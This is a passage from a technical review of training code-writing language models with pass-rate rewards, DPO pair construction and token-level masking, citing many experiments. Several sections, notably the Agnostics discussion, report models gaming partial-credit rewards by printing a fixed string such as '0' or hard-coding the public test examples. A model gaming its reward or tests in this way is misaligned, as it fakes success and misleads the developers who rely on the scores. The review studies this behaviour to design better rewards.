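To find out why the denser reward didn't help, Li and colleagues measured where its updates pushed the model. They took a checkpoint from early in training and looked for problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. They then had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, write a solution that did pass, and kept the 392 problems for which it succeeded. Call that solution y\*. For each problem they made one small GRPO update from the failing rollouts and measured how much the log-probability of y\* changed. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

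Δ ≈ η Σᵢ Aᵢ gᵢ

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and gᵢ is the dot product of the gradients of log π(yᵢ|x) and log π(y\*|x). It is positive if making the rollout more likely also makes the solution more likely. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the sum is proportional to the covariance between advantage and gᵢ. Δ is therefore large only if the programs with higher pass rates are also the ones whose gradients point more towards the solution.

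The measured changes clustered near zero. When the researchers applied the update from one rollout at a time on 20 problems, they found that many groups contained some rollouts that raised the probability of the solution, y\*, and others that lowered it. Adding a reworded copy of y\* to the group with a reward of 1 noticeably raised the probability of y\* under both kinds of reward. That comparison favors the groups with a solution in them, since reinforcing a paraphrase of a program should make the program itself more likely. Also, y\* is one solution by another model, so an update could bring the trained model closer to a different correct program without raising the probability of y\*. Still, the near-zero result is consistent with the lack of improvement in the full training runs.

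Li and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failing program with the solution and identify its errors. They used the answers to sort the programs into "helpful" ones, which resembled the solution and needed only small repairs, and "harmful" ones, which used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or fitted the tests, or were too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. On 116 of those 318 (36.5 percent), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4 percent), at least one harmful program received a positive advantage while a helpful one received a negative advantage, so the update pushed the model toward the harmful program and away from the helpful one.

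A language model assigned these categories, and the second figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked. When they repeated the exercise with other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of problems where a harmful program ranked highest stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent. The share with conflicting updates ranged from 21.5 to 57.5 percent, with the headline figure at the top of that range. One cause may be that the original prompt included each program's pass rate, since leaving it out lowered the share to 41.9 percent with the same judge. The labels also don't fully justify the word "harmful", because a program with a different algorithm may be a step toward another valid solution, and a slow program may give the right answer every time.

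Even with these labels, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one on 202 of the 318 problems. The pass rate gives some indication of which failing program is worth building on, but its error rate is higher than a developer would accept in a test suite.

### Credit that needs no attempt

How badly partial credit fails depends on how easily the model can earn it. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a language for which its training data contained relatively little code. In one experiment they gave a program 0.2 if it ran without error but printed the wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

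A weak model can expect more reward from printing "0" than from honestly attempting the problem. Suppose an honest attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, a 60 percent chance of running but giving a wrong answer, and a 35 percent chance of crashing. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.17, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time.

On held-out Codeforces problems, two runs with the partial reward scored 13.3 and 15.6 percent, while a model trained with the all-tests reward scored 24.8 percent. On a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, the partial-reward runs scored 18.6 and 20.2 percent, and the all-tests model scored 23.0 percent. This drop is less clear because two more all-tests runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9 and 21.6 percent. Models also learned to hard-code the examples printed in the problem statement when programs received credit for passing only those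 public tests.

A program that always prints the same answer can pass many tests, for instance on a yes-or-no problem where the answer for most inputs is "no". It would get a substantial pass rate while doing no more work than the program that prints "0". A reward for running cleanly is still much cruder than a pass rate, which counts only right answers. Breaking ties by counting crashes can also reward programs that print a constant.

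### Making some tests count for more

Wang and colleagues accept that the raw pass rate is a poor reward, and they blame the mix of tests. For 53 percent of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming tasks, over 90 percent of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before any training, meaning that more than 80 percent of its programs passed each one. A program can therefore raise its pass rate more by passing a few more easy tests than by passing one of the rare hard ones.

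Their remedy gives each test a weight that depends on ρ, the share of the group's current programs that pass it:

w = exp(−αρ) / ( N(ρ) + δ )

With α set to 2, the numerator gives a test less weight as more programs pass it. N(ρ) estimates how many tests have a similar ρ, so a hundred equally easy tests together have roughly the influence of one. The constant δ only prevents division by a very small number.

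Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with 100 easy tests at ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones at ρ = 0.20. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and a second passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The first scores higher by raw pass rate, 82 percent to 50, and by the numerator alone, 13.5 points to 10.9. With the full formula, each easy test is worth 0.0015 and each hard one 0.067, so the second program scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135. It may not be closer to a correct program, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. The formula is based on the assumption that rare successes are more informative than common ones. That seems reasonable for a program that uses a faster algorithm, but less so for one that happens to print the right constant.

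The researchers tested these rewards on Qwen3-8B, allowing the model up to four attempts at each problem with feedback in between. Their method combines the weighted score with an all-tests reward. It also reduces the reward for solutions that take more attempts and omits the division by the standard deviation. The row "All-tests, revised" below shows results with those two changes and no partial credit. All scores are pass@1 in percent.

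| Reward | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-tests, ordinary GRPO | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Weighted tests alone | 92.31 | 62.12 | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| All-tests, revised | 91.58 | 61.58 | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| All-tests, revised, plus pass rate | 92.14 | 61.23 | 44.34 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
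| All-tests, revised, plus weighted tests | 93.14 | 62.52 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Rewarding the raw pass rate alone gives lower scores than ordinary GRPO on three of the five benchmarks, which agrees with Li and colleagues' findings. Weighting the tests beats ordinary GRPO on all five, even without the reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues' largest reported gain is 8.83 points on Codeforces, of which 5.76 come from weighted partial credit and 3.07 from other changes to the method. The average gain over ordinary GRPO was 1.26 points when the model had a single attempt at each problem in training and evaluation, compared with 3.12 points with repeated attempts. The lower figure is more relevant because most preference pairs compare single attempts.

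In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit with a simpler score. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to check and revise its own contest solutions. The reward was the square of the share of tests, run in order, that a program passed before its first failure. A program that first failed on test 51 of 100 got 0.25, and one that first failed on test 91 got 0.81. On the newer of two LiveCodeBench sets, the model scored 55.2 percent before training, 55.4 after training with a reward only for passing every test, 59.9 with the unsquared share and 61.6 with the squared share. The scores ranked in the same order on the older set.

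The model learned almost nothing from the all-tests reward here, so partial credit was compared with a weak baseline, and the result does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. Fu and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per problem, where Li and colleagues sampled 16. If a rollout has a 5 percent chance of passing, a group of 8 contains no passing program 66 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a group of 16. Nearly half of the training prompts also included one of the model's earlier attempts. Partial credit may well be useful when full passes are this scarce, and of little use once the model produces them regularly.

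Unlike counting all passes, stopping at the first failure makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Fu and colleagues argue that their reward discourages programs that exploit the early tests, but it would not reliably do so in the second-largest-value example. Program C fails the second of the five tests and gets 0.04, while the lookup table D gets 0.64 if it lacks only the last answer.

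### From a score to a pair

Because DPO uses only the order of the two programs, a small misranking counts as a full preference. If a program that passes 50 of 100 tests is in fact better than one that passes 51, ranking them by pass rate does as much damage at the first step of training as preferring a program that passes no tests to a perfect one. Under RLOO, which uses the size of the gap, the one-test mistake would have a hundredth of the influence of the larger one. GRPO can have a similar problem, because in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1.

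AceCoder's required gap of 0.4 in pass rate crudely restores the information about size that a preference pair loses, because it excludes small differences. It doesn't exclude a large difference that favors the less useful program. The slow grid program passed 84 percent of its tests, enough to count as a chosen program, so it would be chosen over the more useful one if that program passed some tests but fewer than 44 percent.

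Some improvements to partial credit are also lost when rewards are converted into preference pairs. Squaring a score between 0 and 1 never changes which of two programs scores higher, so the squared and unsquared rewards in RefineRL would produce identical pairs. DPO would not gain the two points or so that squaring added in reinforcement learning, unless a developer applied a cutoff to the score gap, in which case squaring could change which pairs are kept. The weights in *Beyond Binary* do change the order of programs, as the example with 110 tests shows, so they could change the pairs. CodeDPO also ranks programs by a weighted count of passed tests, which shows that such a ranking is practical for building pairs.

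In the conflicting updates that Li and colleagues measured, good and bad comparisons within a group of 16 rollouts partly cancel, so the model hardly changes. A pipeline that keeps one pair per problem would apply the update from a bad comparison in full, and only pairs from other problems could offset it.

None of these experiments trained a coding model by DPO on both kinds of pairs. *CodeScaler* comes closest, because it varied the rule for building pairs, but it used the pairs to train a reward model. When some program passes every test, there is a fairly good case for requiring the chosen program to do so, because the developer already has a pair with a clear difference, and partial credit mainly adds pairs whose chosen program the tests have shown to be wrong. When every rollout fails at least one test, the chosen program would still be wrong, but requiring a full pass would leave no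 pair from those rollouts. A wide gap in pass rate is then a sensible minimum requirement, and AceCoder's floor of 0.8 on the chosen program's pass rate would remove many of these problems.

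## Which passing program should be paired with which failing one?

Even if the chosen program must pass every test, one problem can yield many pairs. If three of eight rollouts pass, there are 15 possible pairs, and a pipeline like Miao and colleagues' keeps one at random. The choice matters because the DPO loss falls whenever the model gets better at telling the two programs apart, whatever feature it uses. The model can lower the loss without getting better at solving problems, for example by avoiding crashes if every rejected program crashes, or by writing short programs if every chosen one is short. A developer can influence which features separate the two programs by deciding where the programs come from, what kind of failure to reject and how large a difference to require.

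### The model's own programs or another model's

Most of the direct evidence on where the programs should come from dates from 2024 and concerns models of about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests for instructions from public training sets, and discarded tests that GPT-4's own solution failed. They then sampled 20 programs per instruction from the model they meant to train, or 50 for one of the three instruction sets. They removed programs that did not run and labeled the rest by the all-tests rule, using three to five tests per instruction on average. They paired passing and failing programs at random for DPO and used every labeled program for KTO.

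They repeated the KTO version with programs from four other models to see whether the source of the programs matters. The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

| Model being trained | Before | Own programs | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Codestral 22B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
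| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

Training a model on its own programs worked better than training it on another model's programs in all 16 comparisons. Training on another model's programs still worked better than no training every time, and produced about 60 percent as much gain on average. Larger source models were no better than small ones. On average, models trained on programs from the 33-billion-parameter model scored about two points lower than those trained on their own, and models trained on programs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about one point lower.

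Miao and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO, training each of two models on the other's pairs. CodeQwen improved on all four benchmarks when trained on DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, but by less than with its own. Its HumanEval score rose from 0.829 to 0.860 with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs and to 0.878 with its own. DeepSeek-Coder, trained on CodeQwen's pairs, fell below its starting point on three of the four benchmarks. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 0.707 to 0.695, whereas training on its own pairs raised it to 0.732. The three drops were each about one percentage point, so they are weak evidence that another model's pairs do harm. The evidence that a model's own pairs work better is stronger, because they led to a higher score in all eight comparisons.

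This is probably because a pair corrects a mistake most directly when the model is likely to make it. Suppose a model's usual error on the second-largest-value task is program B, which doesn't remove duplicates. A pair that rejects another model's off-by-one error does little to make B less likely. If the model would write the rejected program only once in a billion attempts, making it even rarer has almost no direct effect on the model's output.

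The more recent *CroCo* (2026) found a similar pattern outside coding, on multilingual tasks. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained by DPO on its own responses. When it trained on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but the outside model was also smaller, so this experiment alone cannot rule out quality. The *PLUM* table supports *CroCo*'s explanation, since larger outside models did not close the gap there.

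Pairs also become less on-policy as training changes the model. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), developers commonly compromise by generating one batch of responses before training and mixing it with existing data. They can instead sample again partway through training. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues did this for two models, the extra sampling raised scores on LeetCode problems by only a further 0.5 and 1.1 points with DPO, and by 1.6 and 0 points with KTO.

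If the chosen program comes from a stronger model or a human and the rejected one comes from the model being trained, stylistic features such as variable names, comments and layout predict the label. The model can then lower the loss by writing more like the other author. Developers have a reason to build such pairs, because the model may have no passing program of its own on hard problems. Style predicts little when both programs come from the same outside model.

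### A collapse on contest problems

The worst published result for DPO on code comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They built preference pairs from CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems that comes with correct and incorrect programs, using the correct programs as chosen and the incorrect ones as rejected. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning method that keeps sampling new programs from the model and rewards those that pass all the tests.

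The researchers had Code Llama 34B write 1,000 programs for each problem, ran them on the public tests in the problem statement, and submitted 10 to the hidden tests. After SFT, the model solved 15.2 percent of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4 percent. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and produced what the researchers call "meaningless code snippets".

DPO did badly with the model's own programs as well as with outside ones. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the model and labeled them with the tests. DPO scored below SFT at all three difficulty levels for models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. On the easiest level, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 percent of problems within five attempts after SFT, 34.2 percent after DPO and 44.4 percent after PPO.

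When all five of the model's attempts failed, however, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen program. That probably happened often, since even the largest model after SFT solved only 10.1 percent of the interview-level test problems and 3.9 percent of the competition-level ones within five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard, the chosen program in most pairs came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, so authorship alone would have predicted the label. The paper does not test this explanation, but retraining without the problems that used dataset solutions would.

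The comparison also depended on careful tuning of PPO. The first version of PPO solved 18.0 percent of the easiest problems, less than half the SFT score. It reached 44.4 percent only after the researchers normalized the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the trained one. For the smallest model, tuned PPO still scored slightly below SFT at every difficulty level. The experiments therefore show that pair training can fail badly where a well-tuned online method succeeds, but they don't show that it must fail. In the same year, *PLUM* and a paper by Miao and colleagues both reported gains from DPO, using on-policy pairs and mostly easier benchmarks.

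### Why the chosen program can become less likely

One candidate cause of the collapse is that the DPO loss does not hold the chosen program's probability in place. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible outputs. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never writes y₃. The data contain one pair, which prefers y₁ to y₂. If the trained model gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the loss is

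L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is 0 and a is positive. A model that writes y₁ 10 percent of the time and y₃ 90 percent of the time therefore fits the pair perfectly. PPO rules this model out because its drift penalty applies to everything the model writes and is infinite for any output that the reference model never produces.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimizes the loss, it still does after the probabilities of all the responses in the data for one problem are multiplied by the same factor φ. Each implicit reward changes by β log φ, which cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. When φ is below 1, the freed probability can go to any responses outside the data.

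Such arguments establish what the loss allows, while the direction of the updates determines what happens in training. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected programs. A small DPO step moves the model's parameters by c(g⁺ − g⁻), where c is a positive number that includes the pair's weight. The log-probability of the chosen program then changes by about

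Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ c( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The first term always raises the chosen program's probability. The second lowers it if the two gradients point in similar directions, as they may when the programs share much of their text. In a large dataset, each of the other pairs also adds a term, so a chosen program can lose probability because it resembles the rejected programs of other pairs more than their chosen ones.

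Kim and colleagues saw this difference between one pair and many in an experiment on general text. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response and another with a similar meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the likelihood of unrelated responses hardly changed. After a step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses had become less likely.

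Program length can have the same effect. A program's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A chosen program of 100 tokens loses 1, which makes it 63 percent less likely, while a rejected program of 500 tokens loses 5. The gap shifts by 4 in the chosen program's favor, so the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which program is correct. If failing programs in the data tend to be longer, the model can use length as a cue on every pair.

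Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined this account. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that even when training works as intended, the logarithm in the loss amplifies the effect of the rejected response. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the probability lost by a pair's two responses can shift to other responses, particularly those the model already favored. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize, 99.99 percent of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in the second. With a modified loss designed to limit this effect, the figure was 10.91 percent.

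This isn't necessarily harmful for code. Pass@1 is the total probability of all correct programs, so the chosen program can become less likely without lowering pass@1 if other correct programs gain enough probability to make up for it. The risk is greater on hard problems, where most of the likely alternatives are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for mathematics and reasoning. It cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance in those areas, and several that attribute this to pairs of very similar responses.

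A common fix is to add an SFT term to the loss:

L = L(DPO) − α log π(y⁺|x)

The new term directly raises the chosen program's probability, with a strength α that the developer sets. DPO's own push fades once the model ranks a pair correctly, but the new term's does not, so it keeps counteracting any later fall in that probability. However, it also trains the model to imitate false positives such as B as readily as correct programs, and Miao and colleagues found that imitating the model's own passing programs lowered most scores when used alone. A related remedy is to run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO. When Xu and colleagues tried this on a safety dataset, the share of safe responses after DPO rose from 55.4 to 71.8 percent.

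KTO is another way to avoid the problem. It doesn't pair programs, so a larger drop in a failing program's reward can't make up for a drop in a passing program's reward. In *PLUM*, KTO had a higher average score than DPO on five of six models. (The paper lists DPO's average on DeepSeek-Coder as 77.4, but the four scores average 74.9.) Zhang, Diao and colleagues link the difference to earlier reports that DPO can lower the reward of the chosen program. Part of KTO's lead may also come from extra data, since it trained on all the labeled programs and DPO trained on only some of them.

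### What kind of failure to reject

Some failing programs make more useful rejected examples than others, though the all-tests rule labels them all the same. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested this by keeping the chosen programs and using only programs that did not run as the rejected ones. In most cases, training on these pairs did worse than using programs that ran but failed a test, and sometimes worse than no preference training at all.

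Pairing A with the crashing program E teaches a model to prefer code that runs, but B also runs. Models usually write code that runs after SFT, so such pairs teach them little. AceCoder excludes programs like E by requiring a rejected program to pass at least one test, while Miao and colleagues' pipeline has no such filter.

Training on artificial failures made all four models worse in an experiment by Zhang, Diao and colleagues. They automatically broke passing programs in one place by swapping arguments, replacing operators, changing the control flow, shifting an index by one or altering the returned value. This method guarantees that the failing program runs and matches the passing one in style and length. After training with KTO on these failures, CodeQwen's score fell from 76.8 to 73.9, while natural failures had raised it to 79.3. Magicoder-DS fell the most, from 66.1 to 61.2, while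 natural failures had raised it to 70.9.

Several things could have gone wrong, and the experiment does not show which did. The artificial errors may be ones the models rarely make. A broken copy also shares nearly all its text with a correct program, so lowering its probability can lower the correct program's probability too. Some changes, such as swapping the arguments of `max(a, b)`, do no damage, so a developer who doesn't run the altered program on the tests can end up labeling a correct program bad. A random change can also leave code that looks odd, such as a loop whose condition is never true, and a model can learn to recognize such code without learning to find errors in code that looks natural.

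Nechnech and colleagues try to pick informative failures from the programs a model has written. For each problem, they first look for a failing program in which some functions pass their own tests and others fail. Such a program is partly right, so its difference from the passing program is less likely to be a crash or a complete misunderstanding of the problem.

### How far apart the two programs should be

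Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best rollout with the worst works poorly when there are many samples to choose from, even though the contrast is clear. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those scoring closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. They then trained four models by DPO on each of the 21 kinds of pair that these seven can form.

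The table shows win rates, in percent and adjusted for response length, when the highest-scoring response is the chosen one. They were measured on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
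| μ − σ | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| μ | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| μ + σ | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models, though the Llama instruct model scored almost as well when the rejected response was average. Pairs with very small gaps did worst for every model. Pairing the highest response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be obviously bad, such as garbled or far too long, so the model can tell the two apart without learning much about good answers.

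Xiao and colleagues did not test their rule on programs checked by running them, and it does not apply directly to that setting. Under the all-tests rule, every score is 0 or 1. If a share p of the rollouts pass, the mean μ is p, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), and μ − 2σ is below 0 whenever p is less than 0.8. The rule then selects a failing program as the rejected response but does not determine which one. Their practical shortcut is easier to apply. It uses the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of the whole set as the chosen one. A random failing program, as in *PLUM*, is similarly unlikely to be the most extreme failure available.

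A difference of a few hundredths in a reward model's score may be noise, but a program that fails one test out of fifty is definitely wrong if the test is right. Pairing that program with a correct one may isolate the case it missed. The poor results for small score gaps in chat are therefore no reason to discard such pairs for code.

Two programs can differ a lot in one respect and hardly at all in another, so size alone doesn't describe the gap between them. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, measure this most clearly, though their main task is designing propulsion engines. A language model proposes a design, and a physics solver checks whether it is feasible and whether its mass meets the target. A separate learned critic estimates both properties. For each of 1,000 requirements, the researchers ranked 16 designs using various combinations of the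 critic's two scores. For each ranking rule, they built 4,000 pairs from the top four and bottom four designs and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them with DPO, keeping everything else the same.

One rule, the hard gate, ranks designs by mass if the critic classifies them as feasible and puts all others below them. Another adds the mass score to the feasibility score multiplied by a weight w. Before training, the researchers also tested each weighted sum as a selector by measuring how often its top choice among 16 designs was right on separate requirements. The table gives all results in percent.

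| Rule for ranking designs | Top choice right, before training | Feasible designs, after training | Fully correct designs, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 1 | 9.0 | 86.7 | 13.4 |
| Sum, w = 0.1 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 31.2 |
| Sum, w = 0.005 | 23.8 | 65.8 | 25.8 |
| Mass score only | 16.6 | 45.1 | 19.0 |
| Hard gate | not in this comparison | 80.4 | 31.1 |

The hard gate and the plain sum produced equally many pairs from the same designs, but the model trained on the hard gate's pairs got 31.1 percent of designs fully right, while the one trained on the plain sum's pairs got 13.4 percent. With the plain sum, 65 percent of the chosen designs and under 2 percent of the rejected ones were feasible, while the two groups had similar errors in mass. The model learned the property that separated its pairs, so most of its designs were feasible but few had the right mass. A coding dataset whose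 rejected programs mostly crash could similarly be expected to produce a model whose code runs but often gives wrong answers.

The table also shows that a rule that is good at selecting designs does not necessarily produce good training pairs. Of the 13 weights, w = 0.005 made the sum best at picking a design. The designs it chose for training were fully correct more often than under any other rule, and the ones it rejected were never correct. But its chosen and rejected designs differed little in feasibility, and the resulting model did worse than the one trained with w = 0.1. That weight was poor at picking designs, but its chosen and rejected designs differed clearly in both correctness and feasibility. By the same reasoning, a reward model that reliably picks the best of 16 programs is not necessarily the right tool for choosing which programs to pair.

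It is unclear how general this is. On the GSM8K school math problems, the hard gate and the plain sum produced nearly identical pairs, and the trained models performed alike. Cieślak and Łubiński also proposed a formula for choosing the weight so that pairs contrast well on both properties. In a preregistered test on software for processing heart signals, the formula failed to match the hard gate for any of three model families.

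Their practice of measuring the pairs before training transfers more easily than any particular weight. None of the coding experiments above measured which cue the models had picked up. A developer can compare the chosen and rejected programs across the dataset by length, author and whether they run. If one of those features predicts the label almost as well as the test results do, the model may learn that feature instead of correctness.

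## Can a pair show the model which part of the program was wrong?

A preference pair shows which of two programs is better, but not where the worse one went wrong. DPO applies the same weight to every token in a program, so if a rejected program has forty correct lines and one faulty line, its half of the update lowers the probability of all forty-one. KTO does the same to any program labeled bad.

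The chosen program can offset some of this, because it often contains the same correct lines. Take A, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, and B, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which the suite can order once it includes a repeated value. Both begin with `sorted(` and end with `)[-2]`. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, split such a pair into a shared beginning, a middle that differs and a shared ending. Write h for the implicit reward of a stretch of code, given everything before it. The DPO loss then depends on

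h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) = [ h(middle⁺) − h(middle⁻) ] + [ h(ending after middle⁺) − h(ending after middle⁻) ]

The beginning cancels because both programs start with the same tokens. The first bracket trains the model to write `set(xs)` instead of `xs`. The second makes `)[-2]` more likely after `set(xs)` and less likely after `xs`, although −2 is the right index in both programs. Ren and colleagues object to penalizing correct code because it follows an error. The two effects on the ending probably largely cancel, since the contexts are so similar. But the loss can also fall if the model learns to write something odd after a mistake, which does not make the mistake any rarer.

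### Why the closest pairs are the hardest

Close pairs such as A and B are informative because they differ in little besides the step that matters. *DCRM* (2025) bases a measure of pair quality on this idea, hypothesizing that the best pairs have many useful differences and few others.

The same overlap makes these pairs hard for plain DPO, because the updates for two nearly identical programs largely cancel. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling "gradient entanglement". DPO can in principle still learn a separate reward for each token. Over thousands of pairs, correct lines appear in both chosen and rejected programs, while faulty lines appear mostly in rejected ones. Ren and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of data, and problems with trustworthy tests are scarce, with only 5,000 problems in the APPS training set.

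### Penalizing only the lines that changed

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Target-DPO, which gets its close pairs from debugging. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a task, a program and tests. If the program failed, GPT-4o received the error message and revised the code, up to five times. These revisions raised the share of programs that passed from 36.7 percent to 67.5 percent. The final version became the chosen program, and a randomly selected earlier version became the rejected one. Removing pairs that differed only in comments, names or formatting, along with some very long ones, left 59,000 pairs.

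They then compared the two versions line by line and marked the lines of the rejected program that the chosen one lacks. Call these lines D⁻. Target-DPO replaces h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) in the loss with

h(y⁺) − h(D⁻)

so training pushes down only the changed lines. The table shows the average of nine pass@1 scores, in percent, on HumanEval, MBPP, their "+" versions, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Target-DPO |
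|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 43.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 |

Plain DPO on the same pairs did not improve any of the three models, which fits the account of why close pairs are hard. Other causes are possible, since GPT-4o wrote both programs in each pair and the learning rate was ten times what Ren and colleagues used.

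Locating errors also explains only part of the gain from Target-DPO. The formula masks the rejected program but not the chosen one, so the shared lines no longer cancel, and the loss falls whenever the model makes the chosen program's lines more likely. This is close to imitating GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues' results for the Qwen base model suggest how much imitation contributes. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and the two versions of BigCodeBench, the model scored 53.3 percent before training, 63.0 after SFT on the corrected programs, and 65.0 after the best version of their method, which adds an SFT term. Even SFT on the programs that failed their tests raised the score to 61.0. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to follow instructions, which a base model has not been trained to do. CodeQwen, which had already had such training, gained 1.8 points from SFT and 4.1 from Target-DPO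 on a similar average.

Two further results support the mask. When Wu and colleagues also penalized one or two lines on either side of each change, CodeQwen's average on six benchmarks fell from 69.6 to 64.1, below its starting score of 65.6. With 10,000 pairs, the Qwen base model averaged 64.1 when the pairs came from debugging and 62.3 when they were made from sampled programs. Both scores are far above its 52.1 before training, so debugging traces help but are not essential.

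### Rewriting one block at a time

StructureCoder, a method from Ren and colleagues, excludes the code that both programs share from the loss, both before and after the part that differs. It parses a correct reference solution into a syntax tree, which represents how the program's statements nest. It then removes one `if`, `for`, `while` or function block at a time and has the model fill the gap five times, given the code before and after. It puts each attempt back into the solution and runs the problem's tests. A passing block and a similar failing one form a pair, and DPO covers only the block's tokens. Training starts with the shortest blocks and ends with whole programs.

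Since the rest of the program is already correct, a failure usually comes from the new block. A problem the model can't solve from scratch can also yield pairs if it can fill some of the gaps. But the surrounding code determines the approach, so the model never gets credit for a different algorithm.

StructureCoder scored at least as high as plain DPO on all eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, the three models scored 7.8, 10.8 and 17.5 percent after DPO and 10.8, 13.4 and 18.3 percent after StructureCoder. To test their argument about endings, the researchers included the code after the block in the loss for the smallest model, which lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 10.8 to 8.2 percent. Adding the code before the block as well gave 8.1 percent, so the beginning made almost no difference, as the formula predicts. On the other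 seven benchmarks, including the ending changed scores by less than two points, and the HumanEval score rose.

Part of the advantage over DPO probably comes from having more pairs, because one problem supplies several blocks. Ren and colleagues tried to equalize the amount of training by running DPO for more passes over the same pairs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then fell to 4.1 percent on LiveCodeBench, below its starting score of 6.7 percent. This shows that repeating pairs can hurt the model, but they didn't test DPO with an equal number of different pairs.

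StructureCoder's success also conflicts with a finding by Wu and colleagues. When they masked the lines shared by both programs, the model lost much of its ability to write code. Their explanation is that a model needs to learn from complete, correct programs. StructureCoder does well while training mostly on fragments. However, it uses whole syntactic blocks, the model's own attempts and a lower learning rate, and it includes whole programs at the end of training.

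### Pairing single actions

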